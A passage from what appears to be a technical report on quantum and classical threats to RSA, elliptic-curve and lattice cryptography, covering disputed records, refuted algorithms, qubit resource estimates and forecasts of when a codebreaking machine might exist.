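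A list of the largest numbers factored would miss recent developments in other measures. IBM (2026) announced in July that it and the University of Chicago had run a calculation on logical circuits that the leading simulation methods on ordinary computers couldn't match, and that they had grounds to trust the answer. Sandia, a US national laboratory, has a benchmark called QUOPS that scores machines from several companies and measures the overhead of error correction on the same hardware (Ivezic, 2026, *QUOPS Benchmark*).

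This is also a problem for Gutmann and Neuhaus's criteria, which are a good test of whether a claim is honest but would make a poor early warning. By the formula that Smolin and colleagues use, Shor's algorithm needs about 194 logical qubits to factor a 128-bit number, the smallest the criteria allow, and 3,074 for a 2,048-bit one. The number of operations grows roughly as the cube of the number's length, so it would rise by a factor of about 4,000 between those two sizes. These gaps are large, but far smaller than the one between 15 and 128 bits. A defender who waited for somebody to pass the test would probably lose most of the available warning time.

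### The elliptic-curve record

The longest elliptic-curve key that anyone claims to have broken with a quantum computer is 15 bits. In April 2026, Project Eleven (2026), a company that sells tools for moving to post-quantum cryptography, awarded one bitcoin to Giancarlo Lelli for recovering the key with a variant of Shor's algorithm on a publicly accessible quantum computer. The company called this the largest public demonstration of an attack that threatens $2.5 trillion in digital assets. The previous record, from September 2025, was 6 bits.

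Bitcoin developers reproduced the result within hours, without a quantum computer. According to Protos' *Project Eleven paid a quantum prize for a random number generator*, the researcher Yuval Adam kept most of Lelli's program, replaced the quantum computer with a laptop's random number generator, and recovered the key in a similar number of attempts.

The trick works because the program tests every candidate key against the public key on an ordinary computer. A 15-bit key has only 32,767 possible values. That many random guesses have about a 63% chance of finding it, and three times as many have a 95% chance. Lelli wrote in the notes that random noise alone will probably recover the key if the quantum computer runs enough times.

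The prize should have required Adam's test as its discriminating control. Gidney had made much the same point a year earlier in a joke paper. According to a comment in sebgan's 2025 Hacker News thread on the VIC-20 paper, Gidney "factored" every odd composite number up to 255 with circuits so noisy that a random number generator did equally well.

Project Eleven's chief executive, Alex Pruden, later described Lelli's result as "incremental progress in a noisy, early field". That seems generous, since guessing gets twice as hard with each extra bit and would never work on the 256-bit keys people use. The 6-bit result may be better, but a 6-bit key has at most 64 possible values, so it needs the same control for guessing. Without that control, there is no credible record for elliptic-curve keys comparable to factoring 15.

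### A fair opponent

A random number generator is the weakest opponent a quantum computer could face. To show a speedup, it has to beat the best ordinary method, and people often disagree about which method that is. Rønnow, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Defining and detecting quantum speedup*, distinguish five claims that people make:

- A provable speedup beats every possible ordinary algorithm, and somebody has proved it. Grover's algorithm has one if the only cost is the number of lookups.
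- A strong speedup also beats the best possible ordinary algorithm, whether or not anyone has found that algorithm.
- A quantum speedup, with no adjective, beats the best ordinary algorithm available. Shor's algorithm has this kind, because nobody has proved that factoring is hard for ordinary computers.
- A potential speedup beats some particular ordinary algorithm, which may be a bad one.
- A limited speedup beats the ordinary version of the same method.

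"Defining and detecting quantum speedup" tested a D-Wave annealer with 503 working qubits for a limited speedup. The task was to find the lowest-energy arrangement of a few hundred magnetic spins, each pointing up or down, with random forces between neighbours. The paper mainly compared the annealer with simulated annealing on an ordinary processor.

The annealer had two misleading advantages. A bigger problem uses more of its qubits, all working at once, while the classical processor it is compared with stays the same size. Some of any apparent speedup therefore comes from extra hardware, so Rønnow and colleagues divided the speedup by the number of spins. Each run on the annealer also took at least 20 microseconds, which was longer than ideal for every problem they tried. This wasted so much time on small problems that the running time rose only slowly as the problems grew, which can look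 like a better growth rate.

After accounting for these effects, Rønnow and colleagues found no evidence of a speedup across the whole set of problems. On individual problems, the annealer was sometimes ten times as fast as the processor, but in many cases it was at least a hundred times slower. One subset showed a hint of a speedup, but the 20-microsecond limit could explain it. An earlier comparison had produced better results for D-Wave because it used general-purpose software on a single processor core, while Rønnow and colleagues ran code written for the problem on the whole processor.

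The result covers one machine and one kind of problem, and the researchers say it doesn't rule out a speedup on others. Their method of comparison has stayed useful for longer. It also explains why a speedup can vanish years after its announcement, when someone finds a better ordinary algorithm, as Tang did for the quantum recommendation algorithm. Something similar happened in lattice cryptography. In 2021 Chen, Liu and Zhandry published an efficient quantum algorithm for a lattice problem, in a range that cryptographers don't normally use, when no efficient ordinary algorithm was known. Researchers have since found one for every version of the problem that the quantum algorithm solved.

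### Two claims to have broken RSA

Claims of attacks that don't use a quantum computer need the same scrutiny. In early March 2021, Claus Peter Schnorr, a senior German cryptographer, posted a paper on factoring with ordinary computers. Its abstract ended, "This destroys the RSA cryptosystem."

Many methods for factoring a number N collect relations. A relation is a product of small primes that differs from a multiple of N by another product of small primes. Enough relations can be combined into two squares whose difference is a multiple of N, which usually reveals the factors as in Fermat's method. Relations are very rare when N is large. Schnorr proposed finding them by searching for short vectors in a lattice, which correspond to products unusually close to a multiple of N.

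In July 2021, *Fast Factoring Integers by SVP Algorithms, corrected* (Schnorr, 2021) estimated that factoring a 400-bit number takes 4.2 × 10^9 arithmetic operations and an 800-bit number 8.4 × 10^10. A computer that does a billion operations per second would finish the larger job in under two minutes. Schnorr could therefore have demonstrated the attack conclusively by factoring one of the well-known RSA challenge numbers. *Did Schnorr Destroy RSA?* (Tsai, 2021) records that the security engineer Steve Weis made this point within days, but no factors appeared.

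In *No, RSA Is Not Broken*, Schneier (2021) rejected Schnorr's claim to have destroyed RSA on 5 March, four days after the paper came out, and wrote that it was at best an improvement in factoring. Léo Ducas, a lattice specialist in Amsterdam, programmed the method to find out what was wrong. He found that many of the short vectors gave no relation, and that getting enough relations would take a much larger lattice than Schnorr had claimed. In a May seminar, *Schnorr's Approach to Factoring via Lattices*, Ducas (2021) traced the general approach back to Schnorr's 1991 paper. The sentence about destroying RSA had disappeared from the new paper's abstract by 12 March, but it was back in July.

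In December 2022, Bao Yan and colleagues added a quantum step to Schnorr's method in *Factoring integers with sublinear resources on a superconducting quantum processor*. They factored a 48-bit number with ten qubits and estimated that 372 qubits would be enough to attack RSA-2048. The estimate was worrying because machines with more than 372 qubits already existed.

The quantum step uses a general optimisation method to find better short vectors, and nobody has shown that this is faster than using an ordinary computer. Yan and colleagues acknowledged that the speedup was unclear. Scott Aaronson rejected the paper on his blog in early January 2023, less than two weeks after it appeared, largely for this reason. In July 2023, Tanuj Khattar and Noureldin Yosri of Google tested the rest of the method by assuming that the quantum step worked perfectly. The method still failed on large numbers,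 because the small lattice that keeps the qubit count low doesn't supply enough relations.

Yan and colleagues demonstrated a method on a toy problem and estimated what a much larger one would require, but the method doesn't work at the larger size. An analyst who counted qubits would have found the claim more convincing than one who asked whether Schnorr's method had ever factored a large number.

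### Two claims to have broken lattices

Before Anthropic's lattice attack of November 2026, two researchers had claimed much stronger results, polynomial-time quantum algorithms that would have covered unstructured lattices. Neither estimated how much computation it would take to break the keys people use.

The bug in Yilei Chen's algorithm was in the last of its nine steps. Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick found it independently, eight days after Chen posted the paper in April 2024. *Scientists Spot Mistake in Proposed PQC-Cracking Algorithm* (The Quantum Insider, 2024) quotes a note in which Chen thanked them and said he was leaving the rest of the paper up in case other people could use its ideas.

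*Exact Coset Sampling for Quantum Lattice Algorithms* (Zhang, 2025) explains that Step 9 relies on a regular pattern in the amplitudes, which unknown offsets in the quantum state destroy, and proposes a replacement. (This is Yifan Zhang, who has no connection with the six-digit factoring experiment.) The cryptographer Daniel Apon (2025) replied in October that the first version required the answer in order to compute it, much like a compiled factoring circuit, and that a later version was based on a misunderstanding of quantum mechanics. Zhang revised the paper again in December, but the new version depends on an extra assumption about the earlier steps.

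The more recent claim came from a more famous author, Daniel Simon, whose 1994 algorithm inspired Shor's. He submitted *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026) on 3 August 2026. In this problem, a quantum computer receives many states, each a superposition of two numbers that differ by a secret number s. The position of the pair is random, so measuring a state gives one random number and reveals nothing about s. A Fourier transform turns each state into a single qubit with a known random number, its label, and the qubit's phase depends on the label multiplied by s. The algorithm has to combine many such qubits to work out s. Oded Regev showed in 2004 that anyone who could do this efficiently could also solve some important lattice problems.

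PostQuantum's *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) gives an almost day-by-day account of what happened next. Several of Simon's proofs were only sketches. On 9 August Apon published a paper identifying a theorem that the argument needed but lacked. Simon's third lemma treated the signs of many amplitudes as independent, but the amplitudes that matter come in blocks with the same sign. Simon posted a revision on 11 August, and Apon replied that night with a one-page counterexample.

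At that point, the algorithm might still have worked despite its flawed proof. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026) ruled that out in *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP* on 15 August, twelve days after Simon's submission. They noticed that his algorithm would behave almost identically if it saw only the first third of each label's bits. They then proved that any algorithm of this general type that ignores so much of the labels can learn almost nothing about the last bit of s. Its advantage over a coin toss is at most about 2^(−n/3), omitting smaller factors. For n = 300, that is about one in 10^30.

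Gupte and colleagues also released a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Bernstein (2026), a cryptographer who had joined the effort to verify Simon's paper, summarised the result as requiring at least 2^(n/9) computational work for each success, compared with about 2^(2n/9) for an older approach. The proof therefore allows a modest improvement on the older approach but rules out the polynomial-time algorithm that Simon claimed.

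Simon added a note about the refutation to his paper on 7 October and posted another revision the next day. PostQuantum reported on 11 October that the refutation still stood. Gupte and colleagues say they know of no repair that would get around it, though they don't claim that none exists.

Even a correct algorithm would have been a long way from an attack. Simon's construction needs more than n^13 of the quantum states, before counting any other resources. Here n is the size of a dihedral coset problem, and nobody had worked out how large a problem an ML-KEM-768 key would produce. Some commentators nevertheless put 768 into the formula and presented the result as the resources needed to break ML-KEM-768.

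## Resource estimates and forecasts of when a machine will exist

A resource estimate is a claim about the size and quality of the machine an attack needs, while a forecast is a claim about the year by which somebody will have built it. Researchers have been making resource estimates for Shor's algorithm since at least 2009, but nobody made one for Simon's algorithm. News stories often take a lower estimate to mean that the machine will exist sooner, although the estimate contains no information about how fast engineers are progressing.

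Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, separated his resource estimate from the question of when a machine will exist. He estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take under a million physical qubits and less than a week. He also supported NIST's draft plan to discourage vulnerable systems after 2030 and ban them after 2035, not because he expected a large enough machine by 2030 but because, he wrote, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow."

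### Building an estimate

Gidney first counts the resources a circuit would need if its qubits were perfect. The circuit uses at most about 1,400 logical qubits at once. One run doesn't give enough information to find the factors, so the computer has to run the circuit 9.2 times on average. That takes 6.5 billion Toffoli gates in total, or about 700 million per run. Estimators count Toffoli gates because each one requires far more resources than most other gates. For each Toffoli, the machine has to prepare a "magic state" in advance and check it for errors.

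Gidney next works out how reliable each logical qubit has to be. A run lasts about 12 hours, and the hardware checks for errors once every microsecond (its cycle time). With up to 1,600 logical qubits, an error could get through on about 7 × 10^13 occasions in each run. He aims for a failure rate of 10^−15 per occasion, which gives a run a 93% chance of finishing without such an error.

The physical qubits in Gidney's model make an error about once in 1,000 gates, so the machine needs extensive error correction. He uses the surface code, which stores each logical qubit in a square patch of physical qubits and needs connections only between neighbours. The strength of a code depends on its distance, the smallest number of physical errors that can change a logical qubit without triggering any of the code's checks. Gidney needs a distance of 25, which takes 2 × (25 + 1)² = 1,352 physical qubits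 per logical qubit. Most of the logical qubits are idle most of the time, and he packs those more densely, using 430 physical qubits for each.

Gidney's estimate has 1,280 idle logical qubits that use 430 physical qubits each and 257 others, including workspace, that use 1,352 each. The total is 897,864 physical qubits, which he rounds up to a million to allow for anything he overlooked.

The run time depends mainly on how fast the computer produces magic states. Six small "factories" inside it together produce one every 25 microseconds, so producing 700 million takes about five hours. Other steps and generous rounding up bring the run to 12 hours. Multiplying by 9.2 and allowing for failed runs gives just under five days.

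Most of these numbers affect one another. On slower hardware, for example, a run takes longer and errors have more time to build up. The designer then needs a stronger error-correcting code, which takes more qubits and slows each operation further.

### RSA-2048, from 20 million qubits to 23,000

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimates that doing so would take 20 million qubits. It also lists earlier estimates, which range from 6.5 billion qubits in 2009 to 170 million earlier in 2019. The paper describes its own numbers as ballpark figures with large uncertainties.

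Gidney's 2025 estimate uses the same hardware assumptions, so the improvement comes entirely from better algorithms and error correction. In 2024, Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher found a way to do the arithmetic in pieces much shorter than the key. This cut the number of logical qubits per bit of the key from about three to just over one half, but it required 2 trillion Toffoli gates, which Gidney reduced more than a hundredfold.

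Much of the saving in qubits came from running the attack for longer. Twenty million qubits for eight hours is about 6.7 million qubit-days, and 900,000 qubits for five days is about 4.5 million. Qubit-days fell by only about a third, although the number of qubits fell by a factor of more than 20.

Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the hardware assumptions, and so far he has been right. In November 2026, *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* used his hardware model and still estimated a million qubits, though it cut the time to 2.66 days. The much smaller estimates published in 2026 are all based on different hardware assumptions.

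*The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) lowers the estimate to below 100,000 qubits by using quantum LDPC codes, which store many logical qubits together in one block. These codes need connections between distant qubits. A Google team objects in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) that each qubit would need connections to ten others, that nobody has efficient software for decoding the error checks, and that the attack would take nearly a month. The team suspects that a larger machine with simple connections would be easier to build. Google is building that kind of machine and so has a stake in the argument, but the objection seems reasonable.

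Long-distance connections are easier with neutral atoms because lasers can hold the atoms in place and move them next to each other. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 102,000 atoms could break RSA-2048 in 97 days. The 10,000 in the title applies to elliptic curves, and by the paper's formula, 9,739 atoms would take about two and a half years to break one 256-bit key. Breaking an RSA-2048 key with 13,255 atoms would take about 27 years.

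The lowest estimate for breaking RSA-2048 within days rather than years comes from the French company Alice & Bob. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it would take 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days. Ordinary qubits suffer from both bit flips, which swap 0 and 1, and phase flips, which change the sign of an amplitude. A cat qubit stores its information in an oscillating field inside a superconducting circuit. Adding photons to the field makes bit flips exponentially rarer, while phase flips increase only in proportion to the number of photons. If bit flips are rare enough, the error-correcting code has to correct only phase flips, which takes far fewer physical qubits.

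Pappalardo and colleagues treat a single bit flip on any of the 22,593 qubits as the end of a run, so each qubit has to last about 100 years between flips. The longest bit-flip times that experimenters have measured in qubits they could still control are 15 and 22 seconds, each in a single qubit. Those times are more than eight orders of magnitude too short. In current experiments, adding photons eventually stops lengthening these times, and nobody has established why. Pappalardo and colleagues acknowledge that the gap may never close. Their alternative is an extra layer of error correction, which would raise the total to about 45,000 qubits and reduce the required time between flips to about an hour. Nobody has yet designed the logical operations for that layer.

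### Elliptic curves

Elliptic-curve keys are easier targets for a quantum computer because they are much shorter. PostQuantum's *IonQ Compiles Shor's Attack on secp256k1 Down to 19,397 Ions* (2026) gives a 2017 estimate of 2,330 logical qubits and 130 billion Toffoli gates to break a 256-bit key. By March 2026, Babbush and colleagues at Google had lowered the estimate to 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates, a nearly 2,000-fold reduction in gates.

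The runtime estimate is based on the speed of the ordinary computer that controls the quantum one. That computer takes about 10 microseconds to interpret one set of measurements and choose the next operation. At 15 microseconds per Toffoli gate, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes. A second version of the circuit uses 1,200 logical qubits and takes 23 minutes. Either version would fit on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, under hardware assumptions similar to Gidney's.

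Google withheld the circuits in case somebody misused them. Babbush and colleagues wrote a program that tested the main component of each secret circuit on 9,000 random inputs, and published a zero-knowledge proof that the circuits had passed. The proof lets other people confirm that circuits of the stated size exist without seeing them, but it can't show that anyone will build the hardware. Secrecy didn't protect the idea for long. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) reports that an openly published design with similar resource requirements followed in June.

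Estimates of the resources needed to solve this problem with cat qubits have also fallen. *Performance Analysis of a Repetition Cat Code Architecture* (2023) estimated that it would take 126,133 cat qubits and nine hours. Pappalardo and colleagues now estimate about 30,000 cat qubits and one hour, which they call an upper bound because they reused components designed for RSA.

IonQ's machine is the smallest that finishes the attack within about a month. Its qubits are trapped ions, which are charged atoms held in place by electric fields. *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days* (Häner, Tripier and colleagues, 2026) divides the attack into about 75 million steps of 29.5 milliseconds each, for a total of 25.7 days on 19,397 ions.

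IonQ's press release said that such a machine "is expected to break" the curve in just under 26 days. In the paper, that is the time for one attempt, which has an estimated 63% chance of success. PostQuantum calculates that breaking a key would take about 41 days on average, or up to 63 days if the chance of success is only the minimum that the paper proves.

The table puts these estimates together. Qubit-days are the number of physical qubits multiplied by the time in days.

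| Target | Estimate | Physical qubits | Time | Qubit-days | Assumed hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 6.7 million | Superconducting grid with connections between neighbours, 0.1% errors, 1-microsecond cycle |
| RSA-2048 | Gidney, 2025 | 900,000 | 5 days | 4.5 million | The same |
| RSA-2048 | *The Pinnacle Architecture*, 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | 3 million | Superconducting, each qubit connected to ten others, 1-microsecond cycle |
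| RSA-2048 | Cain and colleagues, 2026 | 102,000 | 97 days | 9.9 million | Movable atoms, about 0.1% errors, 1-millisecond cycle, many gates at once |
| RSA-2048 | Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 71,000 | Cat qubits, 0.05% phase flips, a century between bit flips, 1-microsecond cycle |
| RSA-2048 | *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, 2026 | 1 million | 2.66 days | 2.7 million | As in Gidney's estimate |
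| 256-bit curve | Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | 6,000 to 8,000 | Similar to Gidney's estimate |
| 256-bit curve | Cain and colleagues, 2026 | 26,000 | 10 days | 260,000 | Movable atoms, as above |
| 256-bit curve | Häner and colleagues, 2026 | 19,397 | 25.7 days per attempt | 500,000 | Trapped ions, 0.01% errors, 200-microsecond cycle |
| 256-bit curve | Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | 29,588 | 1 hour | 1,300 | Cat qubits, 17 years between bit flips |

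Companies that build quantum computers produced most of these estimates. Gidney and most of the Babbush team work for Google, most of the Pappalardo team for Alice & Bob, and all of the Häner team for IonQ. Everyone on the Cain team has a position at Oratomic, a neutral-atom company. A low estimate makes a company's type of hardware look promising. IonQ also sells post-quantum cryptography and equipment for quantum key distribution, so it can profit from both the threat and the defence. Its shares rose about 7% on the day it published the paper, though it announced a new product line at the same time. These commercial interests don't make the estimates wrong. Outsiders can check the number of gates, but it is much harder for them to check what the hardware will do.

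### What the speed means for an attacker

Babbush and colleagues distinguish fast-clock machines, such as superconducting ones, from slow-clock machines, such as those made of atoms or ions. The basic operations of slow-clock machines take 100 to 1,000 times as long. This difference in speed determines which parts of an AI system are at risk first.

Reading recorded conversations with a chatbot requires breaking a new key exchange for nearly every connection. One superconducting machine, at 18 minutes per key, could break almost 30,000 in a year, while IonQ's machine would break about nine. Nine keys a year is still plenty for forging signatures, because a single root certificate may stay in use for many years.

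The estimates also depend on which elliptic curve is attacked. Those by Häner and colleagues and by the Google team are for secp256k1, the curve Bitcoin uses, and IonQ's circuit exploits a convenient number in that curve's definition. NVIDIA's attestation of network devices uses the larger curve P-384. Google's circuits need about 4.5 logical qubits per bit of the key, so P-384 would require roughly 1,700. The number of gates grows as the cube of the key length, so an attack that takes 18 minutes on secp256k1 would take about an hour on P-384, using a somewhat larger machine.

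### Changing one assumption

Gidney assumes that every qubit works. Ivezic (2026) objects to this assumption in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* and cites results from IBM hardware on the effects of defective qubits.

Defects can greatly increase the number of qubits a manufacturer must make. For a rough estimate, suppose one qubit in 1,000 is defective and defects occur at random. A patch of 1,352 qubits then has about a 26% chance of being free of defects. A manufacturer who used only perfect patches would need nearly four times as many qubits, or almost four million instead of one million. If one qubit in 100 is defective, only about one patch in 800,000 is perfect, which makes this approach impractical.

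In practice, engineers would try to route the error checks around the defects, but that weakens the patch, so they would have to start with a larger one. If defects reduced the distance of a typical patch by four, they would start with a distance of 29 instead of 25, and each patch would take 1,800 physical qubits, a third more. The number of extra qubits depends on how common defects are and how well the code tolerates them, and an estimate that assumes a perfect grid leaves out both factors.

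Atoms and ions of the same kind are identical, so they have no manufacturing defects, but they can escape. At the rate Häner and colleagues assume, their machine would lose about ten ions per second and have to keep replacing them for 26 days.

The physical error rate can matter even more than defects. Error correction works only if this rate is below a threshold, which is around 1% for the surface code. Increasing the code distance by two makes logical errors about ten times rarer when the physical error rate is a tenth of the threshold, but only halves them when it is half the threshold. A tenfold reduction then takes more than three times the increase in distance, and the number of qubits grows as the square of the distance.

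*Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) calculates that, with error rates measured on superconducting chips, the median requirement for RSA-2048 is about 4.6 times the usual point estimate. The upper end of the 90% interval is about forty times the lower end.

IonQ's estimate is especially sensitive to its assumption that operations on two qubits have an error rate of 0.01%. PostQuantum put higher rates into the paper's formula and found that the memory would fail in 89% of attempts at 0.015% and almost always at 0.02%. The formula is deliberately pessimistic, and a stronger code would help, but that code would need more than 19,397 ions. Häner and colleagues also had to extrapolate the memory's error rate, because simulating such rare failures would take too long. PostQuantum estimates that the rate they use is about 10,000 times lower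 than the lowest one they simulated.

### What the hardware can do

No existing machine can run any of these attacks, as IonQ's *We Just Published the First Full-Stack Blueprint* (2026) acknowledges. This table compares some of the requirements with experimental results published by late 2026.

| Hardware | What the attack needs | What experimenters have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting | Just under 500,000 qubits with 0.1% errors | 105 qubits on Google's Willow chip |
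| Neutral atoms | 26,000 qubits with a cycle of 1 millisecond | Error-corrected operations on up to about 500 atoms, with cycles of several milliseconds |
| Trapped ions | 19,397 qubits with 0.01% errors, running for 26 days | Machines of roughly 100 qubits, and 0.0084% errors in a test on two ions |
| Cat qubits | 22,593 qubits that each go a century between bit flips | 15 to 22 seconds, on single qubits |

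The figure for Willow comes from Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*. The neutral-atom results come from Cain and colleagues, who also describe a larger array of 6,100 atoms. That array shows that lasers can hold that many atoms and preserve their quantum states, but nobody has computed with it. Other groups have continuously replaced lost atoms, which a machine that runs for days would have to do. These capabilities seem compatible, but nobody has yet combined them in one machine.

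The ion result also comes from a very small experiment. PostQuantum's *IonQ's 99.99% Breakthrough and What It Means for Q Day* (2025) describes it as a world record for accuracy. Keeping that accuracy across 20,000 ions is much harder. IonQ plans a 10,000-qubit system for 2027 and 20,000 qubits for 2028. It has also announced a 256-qubit platform, Superion, but The Quantum Insider's *IonQ Uses Investor Day to Detail Superion Roadmap* reports that the company gave no error rates or logical-qubit results for the prototypes.

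Even if IonQ delivers 20,000 qubits on time, they may not be good enough to run the attack. In its plan for 2028, IonQ promises logical error rates below 10^−7 but doesn't say exactly what that measures. PostQuantum points out that the memory in the attack design needs an error rate of about 10^−11. The design also assumes one continuous grid of ions, while IonQ says it will build large machines by linking smaller ones. The paper doesn't include any overhead for the links.

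The number of qubits is therefore a poor measure of progress. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* recommends looking at how well a machine combines its qubits with error correction, logical operations, connections and speed. The QUOPS benchmark is meant to capture this in a single score. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) calculates that breaking RSA-2048 would require an error rate of 1.8 × 10^−10, or about one error in 5.6 billion gates, for T gates, the resource-intensive basic gates that can be used to build Toffoli gates. According to Pappalardo and colleagues, a quantum computer without error correction can perform only thousands of operations before errors ruin the result.

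They also propose an intermediate test, solving a 512-bit discrete logarithm problem of a kind that some websites still relied on in 2015. They estimate this would take 6,656 cat qubits and 21 minutes. Ordinary computers can already solve the problem, so success wouldn't break anything new, but the test would use every component of an attack on RSA-2048. They argue that factoring a 128-bit number, the size Gutmann and Neuhaus suggest, would leave out some of those components. The test would give defenders better warning than a factoring record, though the warning might be short.

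### When experts expect a machine

BSI, the German agency, does not sell hardware, and its study is one of the more careful sources. In November 2023, Mattsson (2023), in *BSI Status of quantum computer development*, summarised the study's estimate that a cryptographically relevant machine was at least one decade away, and more likely two. In January 2025, BSI changed its estimate to "likely" within 16 years. Bashiri (2025), in *BSI study "The status of quantum computer development"*, cited Google's progress in error correction as one of the main reasons.

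The estimated wait fell from twenty years to sixteen, but the expected date moved by only about two years, from 2043 (counting from late 2023) to 2041 (counting from early 2025). The December 2025 version added that the wait could fall to about ten years, which would mean about 2035, if machines using quantum LDPC codes perform well. Apon, the cryptographer who found the gap in Simon's proof, complained that this line seemed disconnected from the rest of the summary and asked what supported it.

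BSI called its 16 years a conservative estimate, which caused confusion. Mattsson, who works on cryptography at Ericsson, took this to mean that cautious defenders should prepare for 2040, while cautious investors shouldn't count on a machine by then. Bashiri replied that the intended meaning was stronger, that a machine will exist within 16 years with high probability.

The Global Risk Institute, which regularly surveys experts about the date, creates a similar problem by calling predictions "optimistic" or "pessimistic". An optimistic prediction is an early date, which is good for people building quantum computers but bad for anyone relying on RSA. Bernstein mentioned this in reply to Bashiri and said he had had to translate the terms for a security audience.

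In the same reply, Bernstein separated three dates that people tend to confuse:

- Attackers start using quantum computers in secret. His median estimate was 2029.
- Somebody demonstrates an attack in public. His median estimate was 2032.
- Quantum computers become useful to the general public, which he expected to take much longer for most applications.

The three-year gap between the first two is a guess about how much faster a government could move by spending heavily in secret. His evidence includes an $80 million NSA budget for quantum computing, which the press revealed in 2014. He admits the uncertainty is large. Unlike most forecasters, he has made public bets on the date, at even odds, since 2014.

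A much more alarming forecast came in April 2026. *Aaronson Warns* (Ivezic, 2026) reported that, according to Scott Aaronson, experts on quantum hardware now expect a codebreaking machine by around 2029. In his headline, Ivezic calls that date "plausible", which is a weaker claim. Aaronson is a theorist relaying the views of hardware specialists. They know the most about the machines, but many of them also benefit if people think the machines are close. Ivezic has an interest too, since he has written books on moving to post-quantum cryptography.

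Some prominent people expect a much longer wait, including Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, although his forecast was for Bernstein's third date. In January 2025, he said that "very useful" quantum computers were 15 to 30 years away, and shares in quantum companies fell sharply. A company needs customers to justify building a quantum computer, whereas an intelligence agency only needs a key it badly wants to break. Bashiri compared the company's position to SpaceX and the agency's to the Apollo programme.

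Gutmann and Neuhaus are more directly sceptical, doubting that quantum computers have factored anything honestly. For the reasons Gidney gave, the factoring record is weak evidence about when a machine will exist. A better reason for doubt is that the 2026 estimates depend on performance that experimenters have shown only on a few qubits, if at all. No fault-tolerant machine has run any of these attacks, so nobody can compare an estimate with a real result.

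Building a machine by the end of 2029 would require very fast growth in qubit numbers. Going from 105 superconducting qubits to 500,000 in three years means doubling the number about every three months. For neutral atoms, going from 500 to 26,000 means doubling about every six months. That sounds more achievable, but the machine would also have to run several times faster than current ones and keep working for days. Calculations like these may mislead in either direction. Physics World reports that Google's researchers warn against expecting steady progress, because progress comes from overcoming particular obstacles to building larger machines. A company could stay at a few hundred qubits for years, then scale up very quickly after solving the problem that held it back.

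## Past predictions that came early or late

Many older predictions about codebreaking can now be checked, although it is too early to judge the forecasts for quantum computers. Some attacks came much sooner than experts expected, and others never came. In a few cases the warning was right, but defenders ignored it for years.

### RSA-129

Martin Gardner introduced RSA to the public in his August 1977 mathematics column in Scientific American. RSA's inventors included a 129-digit number, now called RSA-129, and a message encrypted with it, and offered $100 to the first person to decrypt the message. One of them, Ron Rivest, estimated that factoring a 125-digit number of this kind would take at least 40 quadrillion years. He assumed the best factoring method then known and a machine that could multiply two 125-digit numbers and take the remainder in a nanosecond.

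The RSA-129 challenge took 17 years to solve. *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage* (Atkins, Graff and colleagues), named after the decrypted message, describes how about 600 volunteers ran a factoring program on more than 1,600 computers, mostly at night and at weekends. The program used the quadratic sieve, which collects relations, the same raw material that Schnorr tried to find with lattices. The volunteers sent in about 8.4 million relations in under 220 days. A parallel computer then took 45 hours to work out which ones to combine, which produced the factors on 2 April 1994.

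Better algorithms account for all of Rivest's error and more, because the machine he imagined was still out of reach in 1994. Atkins and colleagues put its speed at very roughly 3 million mips (millions of instructions per second). Their other figures imply that the volunteers' computers together averaged about 8,000 mips, which is a few hundred times slower. With the quadratic sieve, Rivest's machine could have finished in less than a day.

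Rivest may also have made an arithmetic error. Atkins and colleagues suspect that he used the running time of a factoring method called Pollard's rho and miscounted the zeros, in which case he should have said 4 quadrillion years. Rivest couldn't remember how he had got his figure.

The estimate was out of date within a year. The 1978 paper on RSA gave a formula for the running time of a newer factoring method, Richard Schroeppel's linear sieve. Taken at face value, the formula gives about 11 years for a 125-digit number on the same imaginary machine. That figure is too low, because the formula leaves out one step of the calculation and an unknown correction. Still, anyone who quoted the quadrillions of years after 1978 was using an estimate for an obsolete attack.

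Atkins and colleagues made much more accurate predictions, which few people remember. Researchers had used a 116-digit factorisation to predict that a 120-digit one would take about 950 mips-years, and it took 825. The same sort of extrapolation gave 4,200 mips-years for RSA-129, which took between 4,000 and 6,000. Atkins and colleagues also warned in 1994 that an organisation with a few million dollars could break a 512-bit key in a few months, almost certainly using the number field sieve, a newer method that was overtaking the quadratic sieve. Researchers factored a 512-bit key that way in 1999, using hundreds of workstations over several months.

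Later estimates continued to overstate the effort an attack would take. RSA's research laboratory had based its advice on 768-bit keys on a hypothetical attacker with 100,000 workstations and six months. The team that factored RSA-768 in December 2009 used about a hundredth of that effort. A reader commenting on Schneier's *768-bit Number Factored* (2010) quotes the team's conclusion that nobody should use keys of that length, even for short-term protection of data of little value.

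### SIKE

SIKE, a candidate in NIST's competition for post-quantum key exchange, failed much faster. It was based on a 2011 scheme called SIDH, in which the secret is a route from one elliptic curve to another through a vast network of related curves.

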